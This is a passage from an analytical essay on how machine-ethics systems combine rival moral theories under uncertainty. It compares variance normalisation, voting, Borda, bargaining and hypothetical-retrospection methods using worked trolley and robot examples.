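
W\*(x) = W(x) / (highest W − lowest W).

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend *variance normalisation* instead:

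W\*(x) = (W(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the theory's scores and σ² is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Both methods cancel k, because multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies their range and σ by ten. In the trolley case, the two theories' scores happen to be mirror images, each with a range of 4 and a σ of 1.70, so either method gives the same result as k = 1. The agent switches whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

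The methods come apart when theories distribute their scores differently. Suppose there are ten options. One theory sorts them into two groups, such as those that violate someone's rights and those that do not, while the other finds most of them about equally good:

| Theory | Scores | Range | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Five options at 0, five at 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Few extremes | One at 0, eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 1 | 0.22 |

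The agent must choose between x and y, and has equal credence in the two theories. The first favours x by 1, and the second favours y by 0.5. Range normalisation leaves these gaps unchanged, so the agent chooses x. Variance normalisation changes them to 2 and 2.24, so the agent chooses y. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalisation largely because it gives too much weight to theories like the first.

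### The case for equal variance

Their positive argument starts from *equal say*, the principle that if someone has equal credence in several theories, those theories should have equal influence over what she does. They give two precise definitions of "influence".

The first is geometrical. A theory that scores every option the same cannot affect any decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. Treat the utilitarian scores (−1, −2, −5) as a point in three-dimensional space. The nearest uniform theory gives every option the mean, −2.67, and the distance to it is

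√(1.67² + 0.67² + 2.33²) = 2.94.

A theory's distance from uniformity is its standard deviation, σ, multiplied by the square root of the number of options, so theories with equal variance lie equally far from uniformity. This result uses straight-line distance, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit is not obviously right here. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports range normalisation.

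The other argument is based on the idea of voting power. It concerns someone who slightly raises her credence in a theory without knowing how she will divide the rest of her credence or which options she will face.

1. The chance that this reverses her choice between two options is proportional to the gap d that the theory puts between them.
2. If it does reverse the choice, the theory counts the improvement as d.
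3. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to d².
4. Averaged over all pairs of options, d² is twice the variance.

Equal variance therefore means that a little extra credence in any theory has the same value by that theory's own standard. If only the chance of reversing the choice mattered, we would equalise the average gap instead, but it seems odd to ignore how much better the new choice would be.

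For someone who already accepts equal say, these are good reasons to prefer variance to range. A critic can reply that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake in most decisions, inflating its scores misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with the same three philosophers, says that in a certain sense the search for a clearly best normalisation failed.

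### One menu or all of them

The designer must also decide which options to include when she calculates the variance. *Narrow* normalisation uses only the options in the present decision, which is easy to compute but can produce cycles. Suppose she has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories:

| | Theory 1 (0.4) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Theory 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
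| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, narrow normalisation gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option with more credence behind it wins. These pairwise choices can form a cycle, as when B beats A with 0.7 of the credence, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6. Because the gap is the same for every theory, narrow normalisation also cannot represent a choice between two options, such as whether to tell a small lie, as trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a Kantian.

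Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that this insensitivity can lead an agent to follow a plan that every theory rates as worse than another. Suppose an agent starts with equal credence in two theories and is about to hear a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then face a choice that depends on which theory the argument supports:

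| | Score under theory 1 | Score under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument supports theory 1: bold option | 5 | 1 |
| Argument supports theory 2: bold option | 1 | 5 |
| Either way: compromise | 4 | 4 |

After narrow normalisation, the agent takes the bold option in both cases, because the better-supported theory favours it. But whichever theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so taking the bold option both times is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. If the scores were already in common units, maximising expected choiceworthiness without normalisation would recommend compromising each time.

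*Broad* normalisation uses the variance across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely the agent originally thought each one was. Some decisions can therefore matter more than others under the same theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this approach but concede that it is much harder to apply. They can accept this difficulty because they are describing what makes a choice correct, but a programmer needs a procedure for choosing. Gustafsson also objects that what an agent should do now should not depend on probabilities it assigned in the past.

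### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman built two procedures for reinforcement learning. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, each program uses votes from its budget for or against each action. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the largest total. Each program learns to maximise its own theory's choiceworthiness in competition with the others.

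In *variance voting*, the votes have to reflect each theory's scores. For each theory, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the expected total choiceworthiness of each action. It takes the action with the highest

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ(s) is the mean of Qᵢ over the actions available in s, and σᵢ² is the variance of Qᵢ across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits.

Ordinary Q-learning would estimate these values badly. In one task, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a large man into the trolley's path. Q-learning calculates each theory's values as if that theory's preferred action will be taken at the next step, so the utilitarian values for lying include the benefit of pushing. The agent often lied but then did not push because the deontological votes prevailed. This outcome is bad by deontological standards and saves nobody. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided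 it by updating each theory's values using the action the agent actually takes next.

They trained their agents on small grids where a trolley moves one square at a time towards X people. The agent can walk to a switch, push the man or stay out of the way. X varied between 1 and 10 during training. The agents also received the credences as inputs, so a designer could change the credences later without retraining the agents.

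| Task | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or do nothing | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X rises |
| Push, switch or do nothing | Pushes or does nothing | Switches when credences are similar, and more often as X rises |
| Lie to the guard before pushing | Rarely lies without pushing | Rarely lies without pushing |

Nash voting ignores the stakes in a single decision because neither program gains by holding back votes. Each uses all its votes, so a theory with 51% credence beats one with 49% even if the first would save only one extra life. This is the same as following the theory with the most credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The stakes had some effect when an episode contained two trolleys and the second X was unknown, because the programs held back some votes if the first X was low.

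The programs also rarely compromise when each is trained against a known opponent, because the stronger can always outvote the weaker. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore trained them against opponents that might represent utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial third theory. After this training, the programs sometimes switched.

Ecoffet and Lehman's results favour variance voting, but only by the standard they set in advance, that an agent should respond to stakes and be able to compromise. They trained each variant once. Nash voting was often unstable, and for unstable runs they selected the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium.

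### An option no theory would choose

Variance voting has a serious defect of its own. In the doomsday task, the agent can switch and kill one person, do nothing, or trigger a doomsday event that harms a great many people. The utilitarian scores for these options are −1, −X and −300 respectively, and the deontological scores are −1, 0 and −10. Both theories rank doomsday last.

Suppose X is 5 and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. If we normalise over the available options, the scores with and without doomsday are:

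| | Utilitarian | Deontological | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without doomsday* | | | |
| Switch | 1 | −1 | **0.20** |
| Do nothing | −1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| *With doomsday* | | | |
| Switch | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Do nothing | 0.69 | 0.82 | **0.74** |
| Doomsday | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

Adding the doomsday option changes the verdict from switching to doing nothing. It raises the utilitarian σ from 2 to 140, but the deontological σ only from 0.5 to 4.5. The four lives at stake between switching and doing nothing then count for 4/140 = 0.03, while the deontological objection to switching counts for 1/4.5 = 0.22. The agent now switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 89%, up from 50%. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents likewise did nothing in many situations where they had previously switched. Nash voting was unaffected.

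Sepielli (2013) makes the same objection to range normalisation in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*. The range also runs from 4 to 299 for the utilitarian and from 1 to 10 for the deontologist, which gives almost the same threshold, 88%.

A designer could delete any option that every theory ranks below another. But if she deletes doomsday this way and then adds a third theory that favours it, she has to restore it, even if her credence in that theory is tiny. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits any repair, because no deterministic voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one predetermined voter always decides the outcome. Variance voting respects unanimity, but irrelevant options can change its result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimity,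 though they have no proof.

Gustafsson points out that even adding a duplicate of an existing option can change the variance. If the designer of the double trolley agent lists "wait" and "walk away" as separate actions with the same scores, the utilitarian σ rises from 1.70 to 1.79 and the deontological σ falls to 1.64. Deontology gains about 9% in relative weight, although the agent can't do anything new.

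### Weights that depend on training

Variance voting averages over the states an agent visits, so the range of situations in training also affects the weights. In the simple trolley task, treated as a single choice, the agent either switches, which kills one person, or does nothing, which kills X. The utilitarian gap between these options is X − 1, and the deontological gap is always 1. With equal credences, the agent switches if X − 1 exceeds the square root of the average (X − 1)² in training.

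| X in training | Agent switches if X is above |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 1 to 10 | 6.2 |
| Evenly spread from 1 to 100 | 58.2 |

An agent trained on the smaller range would switch to save eight people and one trained on the larger range would not, even though their designers agree about both theories, the scores and the credences. If X never varied in training, the two normalised gaps would always be equal, so the theory with more credence would win, as in Nash voting.

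The agent's policy also affects the weights, because it determines which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a case in which an agent with equal credence in two theories must choose between two roads. Each theory favours a different road by the same amount, and its favoured road leads to a later choice where its scores differ more than the other theory's. If the agent takes the first theory's road, that theory's variance rises and its weight falls, so the vote favours the other road. The same then happens to the second theory, so the agent keeps switching roads and never settles. Ecoffet and Lehman think an agent able to choose each road half the time would settle, but they did not test this.

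### A scale that theories share

Theories that already share a scale do not need normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues think some theories share one, and recommend variance normalisation only for those that do not. For example, someone who says she used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous is comparing wrongness across two moral views, and we understand what she means.

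Theories are easiest to put on a common scale when they differ on only one point. Suppose two utilitarians agree completely about people, but only one gives animals any weight. The natural choice is to set the units so that a human life has the same value on both views. Andrew Sepielli once proposed using shared rankings to set the units for theories in general, but he gave up the idea because two theories may agree about several sets of options that imply different units.

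The drone at the game reserve has this problem. Its direct route benefits people by 4 and harms animals by 10. Suppose the designer has equal credence in two views, one that gives animals full weight and one that gives them a tenth of that weight.

| What the theories share | Direct route, full weight | Direct route, one-tenth weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of people's welfare | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1.5 |
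| The value of animals' welfare | 4 − 10 = −6 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 12 |

If people have the same value in both theories, the drone should go around. If instead animals have the same value in both, then people have ten times as much value in the second theory as in the first, and the drone should fly straight across. The first reading seems more natural, but neither theory's ranking of the drone's options determines which reading is correct.

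Jacob Ross suggested inferring comparisons between theories from judgments about what an uncertain person should do. Stefan Riedener holds that these comparisons result from ideal deliberation by the uncertain agent and are not there to be discovered beforehand. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could ask experts for choiceworthiness scores directly, or infer a scale from the actions experts recommend under moral uncertainty.

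In the double trolley problem, a designer could ask an ethicist how many people would have to be on the main track for switching to be as good as doing nothing, if she had equal credence in the two theories. If she says eight, the utilitarian gap of 8 − 2 = 6 must equal k × 1, so k is 6. The designer can check this by asking how much credence in utilitarianism she would need before she would push rather than switch. Pushing saves one more life than switching but is 3 worse on the means-weighted scale, or 18 after multiplying by k, so she should be willing to push only if her credence in utilitarianism is above 18/19, or about 95%. If she says 99%, that implies a k of 33. The designer cannot tell from these two answers whether the ethicist was inconsistent or the original means-weighted scores put the wrong distance between pushing and switching.

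## How far the encoding decides the combined verdict

A designer who has decided how to scale her theories still has to choose the scores to scale. Earlier sections gave three ways to score the double trolley problem for deontologists. Swapping one set of scores for another while keeping everything else fixed shows how much the choice matters.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, counting deaths | −1 | −2 | −5 |
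| Deontological, means-weighted | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Deontological, flat ban | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Deontological, caused deaths | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology. She can weight each theory's raw scores by her credence in it and add them, or normalise the scores' variance first. She can also follow only the theory in which she has more credence. Or she can use the *Borda rule*, which Gustafsson discusses as another way to avoid comparing the theories' units. For each theory, she scores an option by taking the number of options ranked below it and subtracting the number ranked above it. She then adds these scores, weighted by credence.

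The table gives each verdict, with the totals for pushing, switching and doing nothing in brackets:

| Rule | Means-weighted | Flat ban | Caused deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | **Switch** (−2.8, −1.4, −2.0) | **Push** (−1.0, −1.4, −2.0) | **Push** (−1.0, −2.0, −2.0) |
| Variance normalisation | **Switch** (−0.43, 0.39, 0.04) | **Nothing** (−0.03, −0.27, 0.30) | **Push** (0.39, −0.58, 0.19) |
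| Borda rule | **Nothing** (−0.4, 0, 0.4) | **Nothing** (0.2, −0.6, 0.4) | **Push** (0.8, −1.2, 0.4) |
| Most credible theory | **Nothing** | **Nothing** | **Nothing** |

Under variance normalisation, the three encodings lead to three different actions. The means-weighted scores make switching a mild wrong, so it works as a compromise. The flat ban makes switching as bad as pushing, so there is no compromise. When only caused deaths count, pushing is a lesser wrong than switching, and the utilitarian's favourite option becomes tolerable to the deontologist. Following the most credible theory means doing nothing in each case, but only because all three encodings rank that option first.

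Now vary the credence, keeping variance normalisation:

| Credence in utilitarianism | Means-weighted | Flat ban | Caused deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.25 to 0.34 | Switch | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.34 to 0.47 | Switch | Nothing | Push |
| 0.47 to 0.75 | Switch | Push | Push |
| Above 0.75 | Push | Push | Push |

A designer whose credence is 0.2 or 0.8 gets the same verdict from all three encodings. At 0.4 all three disagree, but the band where this happens is only 13 percentage points wide, so the first table makes the encoding look more important than it usually is. With raw sums, the encoding can change the verdict at credences from 0.20 to 0.75, but with the Borda rule it can do so only from 0.33 to 0.50.

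This small case proves that an encoding can decide a verdict by itself. It does not show how often that happens, because it contains one decision, three options and a hand-picked set of scores. The encoding can also decide the verdict within a single moral view. The three encodings arguably express different views, since they disagree about whether pushing is worse than switching, and someone who believes in double effect would accept only the means-weighted scores. But if she keeps her ranking and changes the score for switching from −1 to −2, variance normalisation recommends doing nothing, by 0.19 to 0.16. The doctrine of double effect does not determine whether switching is a quarter or half as bad as pushing.

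### Tiny credences and enormous scores

If the designer encodes the flat ban by scoring every killing at minus infinity, the penalty outweighs any finite consideration, however small the credence in the ban. With a credence of 0.0001, her machine would let a million people die rather than switch the trolley. Normalising does not help, because the variance is infinite too. If another theory treats letting people die as infinitely bad, the machine cannot reach a verdict.

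Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a theory with very little credence determines the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows that finite scores can also produce it. In its example, a firefighting robot can reach only one of two burning rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is a 50% chance that they are out. The utilitarian theory favours the left, where the robot would save two people on average. The deontological theory favours the right, because it imposes an absolute duty to save someone in immediate danger.

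| | Utilitarian (0.99) | Deontological (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, and would do so at any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the −10,000 means. If abandoning the collapsed person really might be that serious, a 1% chance of such a wrong is a good reason not to abandon them, just as the diner had a reason to avoid the chicken. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, so on their view no further normalising is possible. Yet they also describe the deontological numbers as "simply a numerical proxy" for the force of an obligation. The proxies could just as well have been −10 and −1. The totals would then be −1.09 and −1.99 and the robot would go left, so in this example the fanaticism comes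 from the encoding.

They propose two other rules. One trims the most extreme scores before averaging. The other picks the option with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, that both alternatives are less so, and that the median rule is not fanatical at all. However, when there are only two theories, the median is the score from the theory with more than half the credence. The median rule then follows that theory and ignores even a grave objection from the other, whether the other's credence is 0.49 or 0.01.

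### Theories that only rank

A deontologist might say that doing nothing is better than switching and switching is better than pushing, but deny that the sizes of the gaps between them mean anything. Her theory is *ordinal*, while a utilitarian who counts deaths has a *cardinal* theory, in which the sizes of the gaps also matter. Philosophers such as William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have studied how an agent should act when its theories differ in structure like this. The designer can either invent gaps for the ordinal theory or discard those in the cardinal one.

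The Borda rule uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options and ignores how much better one option is than another. With a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and either the flat ban or the means-weighted ranking, the machine does nothing whether there are five people on the main track or five thousand, because the utilitarian ranking is the same in both cases.

The verdict also depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the trolley could go down any of three side tracks, with two people on each, and she lists them separately. Under the flat ban, pushing now scores 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 and doing nothing scores −0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 0.8, so the machine pushes. The utilitarian ranks pushing above every side track and the deontologist ranks it equal to them, so each extra track favors pushing. Scoring each option against all possible options, not just the available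 ones, would avoid this, but Gustafsson points out that infinitely many options may be better and infinitely many worse, which leaves most Borda scores undefined.

Another approach groups the theories first. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest adding up all the theories that share a scale into a single "virtual" theory, then holding a vote between it and the rest. In Tarsney's version, the agent follows the group with the most credence. Someone still has to decide which theories belong together, and that choice can determine the outcome.

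### When one theory becomes two

Suppose the designer notices that her 0.6 credence in deontology is really split evenly between the means-weighted view and the caused-deaths view, with 0.3 in each. Utilitarianism, with 0.4, is now her most credible theory. A machine that follows her most credible theory will then push, although doing nothing is better on both deontological views and her moral beliefs have not changed.

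Gustafsson and Olle Torpman once answered this objection with a test for counting theories. Under their test, two views are versions of one theory if and only if the agent is certain that it will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. The means-weighted and caused-deaths views both forbid killing whenever the machine can avoid it, but they disagree when it must either push or switch. The test therefore gives a strange result in the trolley case: the machine pushes now if it might one day face that choice, because the views count as two theories, but does nothing if it is certain that it never will, because they then count as one.

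In a similar counterexample from MacAskill, someone is almost certain that the worse off deserve priority, but unsure how much. Her credence is spread over so many versions of prioritarianism that each gets less than utilitarianism, so she has to follow utilitarianism even though she has little credence in it. Gustafsson replies that if these versions obviously belong together, there must be a right way to group theories, and one can add it to the rule. If they do not, the objection relies on the assumption that we should do whatever is most likely to be right. That assumption is itself a rival rule, and following it can lead an agent through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off. This reply defends the original rule's consistency, but a programmer still needs the right way to group theories, which Gustafsson does not claim to supply.

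Variance normalisation works better here because splitting a theory into identical copies does not change the totals. A designer who cannot choose between several encodings can therefore divide her credence among them, though this can lead to an option that none of them led to alone. With 0.3 in each of the two deontological views, the totals are −0.02 for pushing, −0.09 for switching and 0.11 for doing nothing, so the verdict is to do nothing, which both views rank first. The verdict was to switch when the means-weighted view was the only deontological view, and to push when the caused-deaths view was.

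### Keeping each theory in its own format

It may be a mistake to force every theory into one format. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, note that in voting systems it is hard to compare a utilitarian's scores with a deontologist's verdicts of permissible or impermissible. Their program stores utilities in ranked classes, where nothing in a lower class can outweigh anything in a higher one, and stores duties as a list of forbidden states.

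To choose between actions, it uses *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you take the apple, you can later object that you gave up a good chance of something far better. If you toss the coin and lose, you have no such objection, because the toss was a reasonable choice when you made it. The procedure therefore selects the coin toss, without requiring anyone to say how many apples a holiday is worth.

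Kolker and colleagues extended this in 2025 to plans with many steps. Their planner works as follows:

1. Each theory has its own kind of value and its own way of handling risk. A utilitarian theory averages over outcomes, while an absolute ban on stealing counts any chance of a theft as a violation.
2. The planner discards every policy that is no better than another by any theory and worse by at least one.
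3. It lists the ways each remaining policy could turn out. A theory objects to an outcome if another policy could have turned out better by that theory and was also the better choice beforehand.
4. It picks the policy with the fewest objections, weighted by the probability of the outcomes they apply to. This total is the policy's *non-acceptability*.

The designer ranks the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. If a policy is preferable under a higher-ranked theory, that blocks objections to the policy based on lower-ranked theories.

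They tested the planner on a longer version of the case of Hal, the diabetic who could steal his neighbour Carla's insulin. In this version, Hal chooses an action every ten minutes until his delivery arrives, and he can leave money for Carla.

| Theories | Hal's policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
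| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, with Carla's welfare ranked below them | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The ban on stealing is absolute in its own format, but at equal rank it only adds to the objections that the policy already faces, so it does not prevent the theft. The choice between stealing and waiting depended on the ranks.

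Kolker and colleagues say that allowing compensation partly restores acceptability, because the figure falls from 0.237 to 0.147. But Carla's welfare also has a lower rank in the last row, and in the runs without any rule about stealing, that change alone reduced the figure from 0.109 to 0. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether compensation helped.

In the double trolley problem, with both theories ranked equally, the choice of encoding makes no difference, but only because the planner reaches no verdict under any of the three. With the means-weighted scores, each option faces two objections. With the other two encodings, the planner discards switching at the start, because pushing is better under the utilitarian theory and no worse under the deontological one. Pushing and doing nothing then face one objection each. Ranking one theory above the other would break the tie, but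 it would turn credences of 0.4 and 0.6 into absolute priority.

### Credences that depend on the action

In the rules so far, a theory has the same credence whichever option it judges. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credence should depend on the situation and the action. They say that a small robot with only seconds to forecast an action's effects should rely less on utilitarianism when judging that action. They give similar arguments about unforeseeable consequences, situations that the rules did not anticipate, and acts that go beyond duty.

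Their firefighting robot is now in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save a patient in the right-hand room or a stock of scarce insulin in the left-hand room. Act utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6. A two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not, starts with 0.4. The robot's calculations are unreliable, but the two-level theory judges the right-hand room by a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence rises there:

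| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left-hand room, but the robot enters the right-hand one. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules, including maximising expected choiceworthiness. They compare it to Simpson's paradox and do not regard it as a defect. In Berkeley's admissions figures, an example of the paradox, women did better than men in each department but worse overall because more of them applied to the most selective departments.

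The comparison with Berkeley is not reassuring, because the women there applied to different departments, whereas the robot's theories judge the same two rooms and only the weights differ. The two-level theory gives both rooms high scores, but its weight is 0.87 for the right room and only 0.4 for the left. Letting the weights differ between rooms also gives the encoding more influence over the verdict. With fixed credences, adding a constant to all of a theory's scores doesn't change the robot's choice. But here, if we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the robot goes left. The designer therefore has to justify where each theory's scale puts zero, as well as the size of its unit.

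A utilitarian would add that poor forecasts are a reason to revise the expected number of lives saved, not to doubt utilitarianism. If the length of the blockade is uncertain, the robot can average over the possible lengths.

### Bargains between theories

Defenders of bargaining can say that much of the trouble comes from adding scores that were never meant to be added. In 2009, Nick Bostrom proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate as if an option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, so even a minority has something to trade. The agent then does whatever gets the most votes.

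In the trolley case, the utilitarian delegates have 40% of the seats. Without a deal, all delegates expect a 40% chance of pushing and a 60% chance of doing nothing, which is worth −3.4 to the utilitarians and, with the means-weighted scores, −1.6 to the deontologists. Switching is worth −2 to the utilitarians and −1 to the deontologists, so both sides gain and the parliament chooses to switch. With the flat ban or the caused-deaths scores, the deontologists expect −0.4 without a deal and at best −1 from switching, so they refuse, and their majority makes the agent do nothing.

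The Nash bargaining solution gives different answers, depending on what each theory gets if the talks fail:

| Method | Means-weighted | Flat ban | Caused deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Switch | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nash bargain, each theory gets its worst option if talks fail | Switch | No solution | Push |
| Nash bargain, the agent does nothing if talks fail | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

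The flat ban has no solution in the second row because every option is the worst possible for one of the theories.

With bargaining, the arbitrary scale of the scores no longer matters, so multiplying all the deontological scores by ten changes nothing in this table. The parliament's encoding must still specify whether switching for certain is better or worse than a 40% chance of pushing. A deontologist can at least think about that question, while she has no way to say how many "utils" to subtract for a murder. This is an advantage over raw sums, and variance normalisation shares it. But the verdicts in the table still vary with the encoding. Bargaining also adds a choice about what happens when talks fail. If the default is to do nothing, the agent does nothing under every encoding.

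Nash voting, the closest thing to a parliament that Ecoffet and Lehman built, gives theories equal voting budgets, so differences in their units don't affect the vote. They did not investigate whether training could produce votes that steer the agent into situations where rival theories have a lot at stake, using up the rivals' budgets. A single trolley decision can't test this. It also leaves out one of the main attractions of bargaining, that a theory can concede decisions where it has little at stake in return for concessions elsewhere.

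### Measuring the shares

The claim that the encoding matters more than the credences or the rule is something a designer can test. Ecoffet and Lehman varied the credences and the number of people on the track, but the deontological agent they tested in the double trolley problem always had the same scores. A fuller test would vary everything:

1. Ask people who hold each theory to propose encodings, and drop any that they reject on reflection.
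2. Choose a range of credences and a list of rules for combining the theories.
3. Pick an encoding, a credence and a rule at random, and record what the machine does.
4. Change one of the three, leave the other two alone, and record whether the machine acts differently.
5. Repeat this many times, over decisions like the ones the machine will actually face.

For the trolley case, one can calculate the results exactly, using the three deontological encodings and the four rules in the first table of verdicts:

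| What changes | Verdict changes, credence anywhere from 0 to 1 | Verdict changes, credence from 0.3 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 48% | 11% |
| Encoding | 21% | 53% |
| Rule | 21% | 57% |

If the designer has no idea how much credence to give utilitarianism, that uncertainty matters more than twice as much as the encoding. Once she has narrowed her credence to between 0.3 and 0.5, the encoding matters about five times as much as the credence, and the rule matters slightly more than the encoding. So in this case, the encoding is never clearly the most important choice.

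These percentages depend on what the lists include. Adding a fourth encoding that closely resembles one of the others would make the encoding look less important, and adding an infinite penalty would probably make it look more important. The test also counts every change of verdict equally. A designer could weight each change by how much worse the new action is under each theory, but that requires a common scale, which the theories lack. A simpler precaution is to look for decisions where the verdict changes with the encoding and have the machine refer them to a person.
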